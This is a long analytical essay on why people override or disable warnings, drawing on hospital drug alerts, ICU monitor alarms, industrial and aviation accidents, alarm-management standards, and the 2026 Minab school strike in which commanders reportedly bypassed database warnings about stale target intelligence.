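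A better sign of trouble is that people override strong and weak alerts at the same rate. Doctors in Boston still distinguished between them, overriding 89% of probable matches, 75% of definite ones, and only 37% when the order was Percocet for a patient allergic to Percocet. Prescribers in Alabama made almost no distinction. They overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs that the patient had received before, which is often a good reason to go ahead, but they also overrode 98.8% for drugs with no record of earlier use and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Masud and colleagues suggest that software could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts because the patient had probably tolerated the drug. They also acknowledge that prescribers may be overriding nearly everything automatically, which is hard to dismiss given the near-identical rates.

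Even in Boston, doctors overrode 74% of the alerts that involved both a definite match and a potentially life-threatening reaction. That figure is worrying, although some of those patients had probably tolerated the drug since the recorded reaction.

### Promises to monitor, and harm to patients

At the Saudi hospital, prescribers said they would monitor the patient in 33% of overrides and adjust the dose in 27%. Wright and colleagues point out that doctors may forget to follow up after the override unless the alert itself makes it easy to order the test. Some doctors do follow through. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* followed 154 patients whose doctors had overridden a warning about a dangerous effect on heart rhythm. The warnings led to monitoring, but the doctors seldom changed the treatment.

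A doctor who overrides a drug alert can watch for a reaction and stop the drug, so the override may be reasonable even when the alert is correct about the danger. A commander cannot do this once a bomb has been released, and can only watch before the strike, for instance by sending a drone over the building again. So with an equally accurate checker, a smaller share of the commander's overrides would be appropriate.

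Researchers know much less about harm from overrides than about override rates. Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues examined harm. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study that reported outcomes specifically for allergy alerts, in which overrides did not often lead to harm. But Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug. These findings are compatible because most overridden allergy alerts are false, so the average override does little damage and the danger is concentrated in the few alerts that doctors should have heeded.

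### Overload or habituation

People commonly blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but the term covers at least two ideas. One is overload, in which people get so many alerts, many of them useless, that they can't pick out the ones that matter. The other is habituation, in which an alert loses its effect as people get used to it. A hospital that blamed overload would remove useless alerts, while one that blamed habituation might change how the alerts look.

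Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the two explanations, overload and habituation, with records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The records covered three and a half years and included about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as a prompt that a patient was due for a vaccine. Under the overload explanation, clinicians would accept fewer alerts when they had more patients, more complex cases, more alerts per visit or more repeated alerts. Habituation would instead make acceptance of a new reminder start high and then decline.

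Clinicians with more patients or more visits accepted about as many reminders as other clinicians. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood of accepting any one of them. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher.

Ancker and colleagues could follow only six new reminders for long enough to test habituation. Acceptance of one, for flu shots, peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already received the shot elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly before declining, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues concluded that their results fit overload and did not support habituation.

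The case for overload is weaker than it seems. Ancker and colleagues counted repeated alerts for the same patient as a sign of overload because repeats tend to be uninformative, but habituation also involves seeing the same alert again. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were, unexpectedly, more likely to accept reminders, which overload doesn't predict. The clinicians were already seeing more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they might have become used to reminders in general before the six new ones appeared. The typical clinician accepted practically none of the drug alerts, which left little room for acceptance to fall further.

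Evidence from other studies is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as habituation would predict. They also cite a review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode, which counts against overload as an explanation. Override rates for the painkiller alerts stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no steady rise. People apparently don't tire of every alert, and the painkiller alerts appeared only for patients with a relevant gene, which was an advantage.

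Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time, while those who had accepted the first alert overrode 58% of the repeats. Fatigue might explain this, but so might consistency, which is a simpler explanation. A clinician who has looked into an alert and found it wrong has no reason to change their mind when the same alert comes back with nothing new.

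Either way, if a strike checker runs at planning, before takeoff and again before release, and a planner overrides its first objection, the second and third will probably have little effect unless they bring new evidence. Because workload had no effect, a commander with only a few strikes a day might still dismiss objections. But the clinicians were not under fire, and their records contained no measure of time pressure.

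In interviews reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff complained about irrelevant alerts and alerts that arrived at the wrong moment, such as when they had just opened a patient's chart to do something else. One group reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts because they had stopped depending on them. One person said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey that asked commanders whether a machine's objections tired them could therefore get a reassuring answer from people who had stopped reading the objections.

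### Alarms at the bedside

Patient monitors in intensive care sound an alarm when a heartbeat, blood pressure or oxygen reading looks dangerous. The alarms only warn staff, so the risk is that no one responds.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital during March 2013. They counted 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

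Four nurse scientists compared all 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm with the patients' other readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false, which makes the predictive value about 11%. The monitors produced only about one false rhythm alarm for every four hours of monitoring, but real emergencies were much rarer. The same arithmetic applies to the strike checker.

Some causes were mundane, such as toothbrushing, which can shake the electrodes enough to imitate a deadly heart rhythm. One patient's heart beat at 130 to 135 a minute while the alarm limit stood at 130. Nobody changed the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Another patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the electrode readings, produced 45% of the alarms the nurses examined, so the 88.8% false share might have been quite different in another month. The false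 share also depended on the type of alarm, from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat.

Even true alarms rarely needed a response. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, and 502 were true. Of those, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients, five of whom died, three of them with orders not to resuscitate. A nurse who assumed that any given alarm could wait would nearly always have been right, but the exceptions included these 12 episodes.

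The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the body that accredits most American hospitals, describes one such exception. In 2010, a 60-year-old man was in intensive care with a head injury from a falling branch. His rising heart rate and falling oxygen level both set off alarms, but staff responded only after about an hour, when another alarm signaled that he had stopped breathing. He had suffered irreversible brain damage, and the hospital took him off life support several days later.

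Between January 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. A US Food and Drug Administration database lists 566 alarm-related deaths from January 2005 to June 2010. Both counts are probably too low. Reporting to the Joint Commission is mostly voluntary, and the Commission warns that its figures can't show how common these events are.

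These figures also do not count deaths from alarm fatigue. In 30 of the 98 events the alarm system was absent or inadequate, in 25 people could not hear the alarm everywhere they needed to, and in 21 the settings were wrong. An event could have several causes. The Joint Commission also lists other contributing factors and calls alarm fatigue the most common of them, but it gives no number. In 36 events someone had inappropriately switched an alarm off, which is the clearest evidence that staff had come to reject their alarms.

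Newer equipment has not solved this problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers sensors that patients wear on ordinary wards. Of the 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 found mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and 14 found mainly positive ones. In some studies, staff or researchers deliberately disabled or omitted alarms because nurses had previously been unable to keep up with them.

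## Alarm floods and disabled alarms in industrial plants and aviation

When a doctor overrides a drug alert, the software records both the alert and the override. Warnings can also fail without leaving such a record, because alarms arrive faster than anyone can read them or because an organization has turned an alarm off. Both problems have contributed to disasters in industry and aviation. Refineries and chemical plants now have numerical limits on how many alarms one person should receive.

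### Alarm floods at Milford Haven and Three Mile Island

On the morning of July 24, 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Operators kept one unit running, a cracker that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels. One vessel's outlet valve had stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid flowed in but couldn't get out. The excess passed into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and filled a drum meant to catch liquid before it reaches the flare. About five hours after the storm, the drum's outlet pipe broke, and some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and repairs cost about £48 million.

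The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. To deal with an alarm properly, an operator has to work out the cause, choose a remedy and watch whether it works. Later industry guidance allows about ten minutes for this, so the 275 alarms would have kept both operators busy for 23 hours. They could do little more than acknowledge each alarm, which silences it but doesn't fix the fault. The priority labels didn't help much either, because 87% of the system's 2,040 alarms were labelled high priority, including many that only gave information.

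The flood of alarms was one of several causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists inadequate maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators' screens gave no overview of the process. A display comparing the flow into and out of the vessel might have revealed the blockage without any alarm.

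Many of the 275 alarms may well have been true, since one blocked vessel can push pressures and levels out of range all along the line. The psychological experiments and hospital studies mostly concern alarms that people ignore because they are usually wrong, but in a flood even accurate alarms are useless if nobody has time to read them. A strike checker could produce a similar flood if, for example, one outdated map put dozens of targets in doubt at once.

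Concern about alarm floods goes back to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the presidential commission on the accident found that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind. The control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

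### Inhibited alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and exploded, killing 11 people. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that he had found an alarm system "inhibited" about a year earlier. In this mode, a detector still reports gas or fire to a control panel but doesn't sound an alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010) reports that Williams complained about the practice repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion. His superiors had explained that they did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m.

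Accounts differ on what the crew had inhibited. Claims Journal (2010) reported that they had inhibited the general alarm, which alerts the whole rig. The U.S. Coast Guard's official investigation (2011) describes a narrower practice, in which the crew routinely inhibited certain gas detectors. Someone on watch had to sound the general alarm by hand in any case.

Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed Williams' account. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* summarizes the company's reply, which included part of a favorable inspection report on the gas detectors from that April and statements from crew members who had heard alarms. But the Coast Guard reports that an audit seven months before the explosion found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The audit also found faults on a panel near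 the drill floor that left the detection system inoperable, and the driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know about them.

It is unclear whether a fully working alarm would have saved anyone. In WBUR's *Worker* (2010), Williams says the alarm would probably have sounded before the explosion. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* objects that the bridge crew could still see the inhibited detectors on their panel. It adds that crews inhibit detectors in places such as welding shops, where smoke is normal, and cabins, where shower steam can set them off.

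Events on the bridge support gCaptain's doubts. Several gas alarms reached the bridge just before the first explosion. The officer on watch could have sounded the general alarm or shut down the engines, but she did neither. The engines may have ignited some of the gas, and the Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area. But the officer had very little time, and Transocean had given her no training or procedure for deciding when to shut the engines down. A shutdown might also have let the rig drift and damage its connection to the well.

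The crew had also disabled an automatic shutdown, which worked like a hard stop. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency, sat in an enclosure filled with pressurized air to keep gas out. The shutdown cut power to the panel if the pressure dropped. Opening the enclosure's doors was enough to trigger it, and someone then had to clear and restart the panel. The crew left the shutdown permanently bypassed to avoid these interruptions. A colleague had told the chief electrician that the bypass was already five years old and that Transocean's other rigs ran the same way.

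The Coast Guard could not determine whether gas ignited at that panel. But the crew's reason for bypassing the shutdown would apply to other hard stops too. If people can't override a false alarm when it happens, they have a strong incentive to disable the whole mechanism. Operators can't overrule a weapon like MinAI after launch, so they might turn off its recognition software before the mission.

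### The altitude warning at Guam

On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit high ground while approaching the airport on the Pacific island of Guam. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Guam's air traffic controllers had a minimum safe altitude warning program, which compares a plane's altitude with the terrain and alerts the controller if the plane is too low. It gave no alert for flight 801 because the FAA had disabled it in almost all of the airspace around Guam.

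Investigators first noticed the restriction on the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) when they examined the radar facility after the crash. The *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) traces it to settings that staff at Guam prepared in March 1993. To eliminate numerous nuisance alerts, the settings limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. The ring makes up less than 4% of the area within 55 nautical miles, and a plane about to land is far from it.

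The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and concluded that the original settings would have produced an alert about 64 seconds before impact. According to the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces the board's conclusions, this would have given the controllers time to pass on the warning and the crew time to avoid the accident. The NTSB also found the FAA's quality assurance for the system inadequate.

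NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* gives the probable cause of the crash as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other crew members' failure to check what he was doing. It lists the FAA's intentional restriction of the warning and its failure to manage the system as contributing factors.

The staff at Guam were probably right that most of the alerts were useless, since Friedman-Berg and colleagues later estimated that most low-altitude warnings elsewhere were useless too. But excluding only the places that produced the most nuisance alerts would have reduced the interruptions and kept more of the protection.

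Restricting a warning in this way can also make a safety record look better. Suppose the command that receives 543 objections per 10,000 strikes at the low base rate ran its checker on only 3.6% of its strikes, the same proportion as the ring at Guam. If those strikes were typical, it would receive about 20 objections. Commanders could heed all of them, for an override rate of zero, but the checker would catch only about two of the 50 bad strikes. An auditor would notice the problem only by asking how many strikes the checker never examined.

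### Limits on alarms per operator

After accidents such as Milford Haven, the process industries, which include refineries and chemical plants, developed detailed guidance on alarms. Three documents are especially influential:

- EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The current edition is the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).
- ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation, which first published it in 2009. The current edition is ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016).
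- IEC 62682 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's version. According to InTech, the leaders of the American committee also led work on the first edition, published in 2014. The current edition, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), made minor technical changes to bring it into line with the American one.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which guides the British regulator's inspectors, lists the European edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* says that OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, recognizes ISA-18.2 as good engineering practice.

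*Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, collects the main limits. Its EEMUA figures come from the 2013 third edition.

| Measure for one operator's console | Target | Poor | Origin of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | over 2 | All three |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | over 20 | ISA and IEC |
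| Share of time in a flood | under 1% | over 2.5% | ISA and IEC |
| Stale alarms (active for a day or so) | under 5 | over 20 | ISA and IEC; EEMUA allows under 10 |
| Shares by priority | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | a large deviation | All three |

A flood starts when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each received them at about 13 times the rate that starts a flood. The share of alarms with a high priority was 87%, compared with a recommended share of about 5%. The Safety Centre notes that too many high-priority alarms mean either that the plant is grossly unsafe or that the priorities are wrong.

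The target of one alarm per ten minutes, or 144 a day, is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act and see the process recover. Companies often accept more. A typical performance report reproduced by the equipment maker Emerson has a target of fewer than 288 alarms a day, with action required above 432. Chemical Engineering, a trade journal that carried the same article, says companies often copy their targets from the three documents but may set their own action limits.

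An average alarm rate can hide a dangerous flood. The Safety Centre points out that operators have little need of alarms while a plant is stable and need them most during an upset, which is when most alarm systems fail. Spread over a 30-day month, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have raised the average by only about 0.06 per ten minutes. They might not have broken the 1% limit on time spent in flood either, because even if alarms had flooded in for all five hours between the storm and the explosion, that would have been only 0.7% of the month. They would easily have exceeded the limit on alarms in any single ten-minute period.

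A plant with few alarms could meet all of these limits even if every alarm were false. The standards therefore also regulate what may become an alarm.

### A defined action for every alarm

The Safety Centre, drawing on ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that requires no action should not be an alarm. EEMUA 191 has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts, which let a plant display or record useful information without interrupting anyone. *IChemE's Milford Haven incident summary* recommends documenting the necessary response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor.

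Plants apply the rule through a process called rationalization. A team from several disciplines reviews the possible alarms one at a time. For each, the team has to justify having the alarm, choose the reading that triggers it, assign a priority and record the reasons. The plant then removes the alarms that the team rejects. Such a review of the gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon's bridge would have raised the question of how the crew should respond to them, because the crew had no procedure for when to shut down the engines.

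Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work, so an existing plant may start with its "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. Many of these are chattering alarms, which switch on and off rapidly when a reading hovers around its limit. Engineers can fix this with a deadband, a gap between the reading that starts an alarm and the reading that ends it. If an alarm starts when a tank is 90% full, it might not clear until the level falls to 87%, so small ripples at 90% no longer set it off repeatedly. The San Francisco patient whose heart rate stayed close to the monitor's limit might have needed only this sort of adjustment.

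### Authorized ways to silence an alarm

The standards accept that people sometimes have good reasons to silence an alarm. IEC 62682 distinguishes three ways of doing so:

- An operator can shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it temporarily. The system should bring it back, for example after a time limit.
- Engineers can suppress an alarm by design, so that it stays silent when it would be meaningless. A low-flow alarm on a pump that is switched off is an obvious case.
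- Staff can take an alarm out of service, usually for repairs or maintenance.

Each plant sets its rules on shelving, roles and responsibilities in a document called an alarm philosophy. IEC 62682 provides for displays of all alarms currently shelved, suppressed or out of service, for records of shelving, for reviews at shift changes, and for returning alarms to service. "Highly managed" alarms, the most important ones, have extra requirements. The standard also covers monitoring for unauthorized suppression, which in practice means comparing the alarms that are silent with those approved for silencing.

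Under these rules, Transocean's crew could still have silenced a detector near the showers, and the FAA could still have excluded a troublesome hill. But a time limit would have made it hard to keep an alarm silent for a year just to avoid waking people. A change to the altitude warning's settings would have needed a documented reason, and a display of suppressed alarms would have shown every new shift the gap in coverage. These measures don't help if managers renew the suppression each time it expires. Williams reported the inhibited alarms, and his supervisors told him to leave them as they were.

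### How many plants meet the limits, and how hospitals compare

There are few recent public figures on how many plants meet the limits. Control's *Alarm awareness, management on the upswing* (2016) reports an ARC Advisory Group survey of nearly 200 users, consultants and suppliers. More than 70% of users were taking steps such as rationalizing alarms, adopting management programs and complying with the standards, and almost half of the respondents had rationalized alarms on site. These answers show that people had adopted the methods, but a plant can review all its alarms and still have floods. Consultants and suppliers who sell alarm management may also be keener on it than staff at the average plant.

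A plant can check its own performance from its logs. In an engineering thesis, Hills (2016) used standard software to compare companies' alarm data with the limits in all three documents. Companies usually don't publish such results, so outsiders know much less about alarm rates in refineries than about override rates in hospitals.

Hospital studies of drug alerts usually report the share that doctors override, which draws attention to the doctors' behavior, while plants count the alarms that reach each operator and treat an excess as a design fault. The Safety Centre warns that operators who get too many alarms in normal running will stop believing them and habitually ignore them. On this view, the remedy is to change the alarms, and telling operators to be more vigilant would achieve little.

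The intensive care units in San Francisco were overloaded by the plants' measure. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, or about 1.3 every ten minutes, so a nurse looking after two patients would have received about 2.6. That is above the level the Safety Centre calls poor. If the monitors' silent messages also counted as alarms, the nurse would have received about 17 every ten minutes, which amounts to a flood lasting the whole shift. Many of those messages probably required no action, however, and a plant would record them without raising an alarm.

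On a day with 400 strikes, about as many as HRA recorded in Iran on March 9, 2026, the hypothetical strike checker would object to about 22 of them at the low base rate. That is far fewer than the 144 alarms a day that a plant operator can handle. But about 20 of the 22 objections would be false alarms, and an officer could need hours on each file to find the two that were right.

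## The bypassed database warnings before the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). One of the buildings they hit was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. US military databases had carried warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date, and three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed them. This is the closest known case to a commander overriding a machine's objection to a strike, but the warnings concerned the age of the information and were not designed to judge whether a strike was sound.

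### A school that the database listed as a base

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to a CNN report cited by Common Dreams, though Bloomberg dates the end of the construction work to 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. Reuters also found the school's website, which had photographs of its pupils, and its entry in a local business listing (cited in Airwars, 2026).

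Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, however, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile site, according to Iran International's *CENTCOM chief says Iran school was on active missile site* (2026). But the satellite images show that the school was separate from the base next door, and missiles in the base would not have made the school a military building.

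In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from the Los Angeles Times, and adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

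The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the official database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. The agency also runs MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. Each potential target has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, military agencies and commands must maintain the intelligence filed under it.

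### The warnings and the strike

CNN published its account of the warnings on July 7, 2026. The fullest summary is 袁's (2026) Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. In the last stage before the war, and for weeks after it began, Pentagon leaders kept pressing subordinate officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts had too little time to update everything, so they began with "high-level" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many "low-level" targets, including the school, were still based on old information when the war began.

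Both MIDB and MARS showed that information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway, and two of CNN's three sources gave "expediency" as the reason. The sources also said the decision had directly contributed to the strike on the school, Cohen wrote in a CNN follow-up later in July, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

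The summaries of CNN's report describe the warnings slightly differently. Common Dreams writes of messages that senior officials received, while The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) refers to alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. Neither explains whether an officer had to do anything to get past a warning, such as typing a reason, so the warnings may have been soft stops or just text on a screen.

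A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 a.m. and the second hit the building less than a minute later. The school had begun sending children home because of the war, but many parents said they had half an hour's notice or less.

Sources disagree about how many people died:

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, which Cohen cites | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |
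| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers |
| Airwars | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children |
| CNN, in July | nearly 200 |

The prosecutor's figure replaced an earlier official total of 168. His count and Airwars's are the most reliable because both are based on lists of named victims. An Iranian official said about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first, which may explain why early totals were higher.

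### An investigation that remains unpublished

Within two weeks of the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had found the United States responsible. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, and the command has held them since. The Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have reviewed all the imagery and intelligence as well, but by early July nobody had ordered it to. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

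In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on November 3, at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats this and lists the reported findings as flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI. The elections have passed, and the report does not appear to have come out. The claim that commanders bypassed the warnings still depends on CNN's three unnamed sources.

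If the preliminary findings are right, the attackers struck the school by mistake, believing it was part of the base. Whether the strike was also unlawful depends largely on what they did to verify the target, and a warning they knew about and bypassed would count against them. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

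### A true warning that could not pick out the school

The warning on the school's entry was correct, because the information was old. But a commander deciding whether to strike needs to know whether the entry still describes the target correctly, and old entries often do, since a building listed as a barracks in 2013 is usually still a barracks. The fewer correctly identified targets carried the same warning, the stronger the evidence it gave that the school's entry was wrong.

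No published account appears to give that share. The nearest thing to a figure is the statement that "many" low-level targets had not been updated. Suppose, then, that a list of 1,000 targets includes 50 bad ones, which is the middle estimate of the base rate, and that all 50 carry the warning:

| Share of sound targets with the warning | All targets with the warning | Share of those that are bad |
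|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 810 | 6% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 5% |

If only a tenth of the sound targets carried the warning, it would have been a strong reason to look at the school again. If 80% did, a commander would have learned almost nothing about that building from seeing it. The last row may be the true one, since the Xinhua summary describes the notices as covering information on Iranian targets in general.

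An uninformative warning can still be worth obeying if it leads someone to better evidence. Here the obvious next step was to check a recent satellite image. One from December 2025 showed what appeared to be many people playing in the school's yard. If such an image has a likelihood ratio of 30, it would raise the chance that the target was bad from 6% to about 66% in the 80% case.

The number of pictures makes rechecking difficult. If rechecking a target took one analyst an hour, which is only a guess, the 810 targets in that case would take twenty analysts a working week. Commanders could also have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list. Updating the mobile targets first made sense, because a launcher's position may be wrong within hours, but a building can usually wait. If Cooper is right about the cruise missiles, there was a reason to attack the base early, but it applied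 to the missiles and whatever held them, and hardly to every building that an old map placed inside the fence.

The age of the data may not have been the only fault. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for roughly three years and the playground markings were visible from space. An image from 2019 should have shown a school, so someone must have misread it or failed to change the entry. CNN's account, in which some of the information was a decade old, better matches the compound as it was in 2013. Both accounts could be true if reviewers had newer pictures but kept the old label. In that case, a warning about age could have prompted another review like the ones that had already failed.

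### Four explanations for the bypass

CNN's sources say commanders deliberately traded accuracy for speed, going ahead with intelligence they knew was partly old because they wanted targets for the opening of the war. This explanation has the most direct support, but the evidence is modest because it rests on two anonymous people's view of other people's motives. It also doesn't establish how many decisions the commanders made. Hospital override rates come from thousands of separate choices about separate patients, whereas a commander could have bypassed every warning at once by approving the whole list, without weighing any of them.

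The evidence for alarm fatigue is much weaker. Fatigue requires a history of warnings that needed no action, and nobody has reported one. The Decoder does mention that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Officers may have worked with outdated entries for years, but it isn't known whether those entries carried warnings or what anyone did about them. The order in which analysts worked also counts against fatigue to some extent, because a command that no longer cared about old data would have had little reason to update its high-level targets.

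The lack of staff is better documented. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's investigation. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Staff shortages are hard to separate from haste, since the same analysts could have checked a larger share of the targets with another month or a shorter list.

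The unconnected databases explain why the warnings contained so little detail, but not the decision to bypass them. If the 2019 note had reached the official database, commanders might have read that an analyst believed the building was a school, and even people in a great hurry would probably have stopped at that. In the letter, Kaine asks why the analyst's concerns "were ignored", but if the Los Angeles Times is right, the people choosing targets never saw them.

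In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said human analysts had missed changes in the imagery and publicly available information about the school. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare old and new images of the site. Albergotti thought reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt this target. CNN's later report weakens that defense, because the database warnings had given them a reason to doubt it.

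The reviewers may never have seen it. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software in which they prepared strikes, to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. They appear to have relied on the absence of an alert, though the software may not have had such an alert at all. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

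The military probably has records that could separate these explanations:

- Logs from quieter months would show how officers treated the same warnings when nobody was rushing them. If they had rechecked most flagged targets until early 2026 and then stopped, haste is the likelier cause. If they had been clicking past the warnings for years, fatigue or custom is.
- Approval times would show whether commanders considered targets one by one or passed the list as a whole.
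- Requests for rechecks that went unanswered would point to a lack of staff.
- Copies of what reviewers saw in Maven would show whether the databases' warnings appeared there.

It is also unclear whether anyone at Central Command began target vetting, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target, for the Minab site. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Investigators have interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what the investigators learned, so that only a handful of officers could read it, even while other commanders were still bombing Iran.

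### What Maven can flag now

After the strike, Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon's Maven office to revise the software in dozens of ways, according to Bloomberg reporting from September 2026 cited by The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also feeds more public information into the targeting process and has tightened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. Palantir says the new functions look for factors that would disqualify a target and for errors that human reviewers missed.

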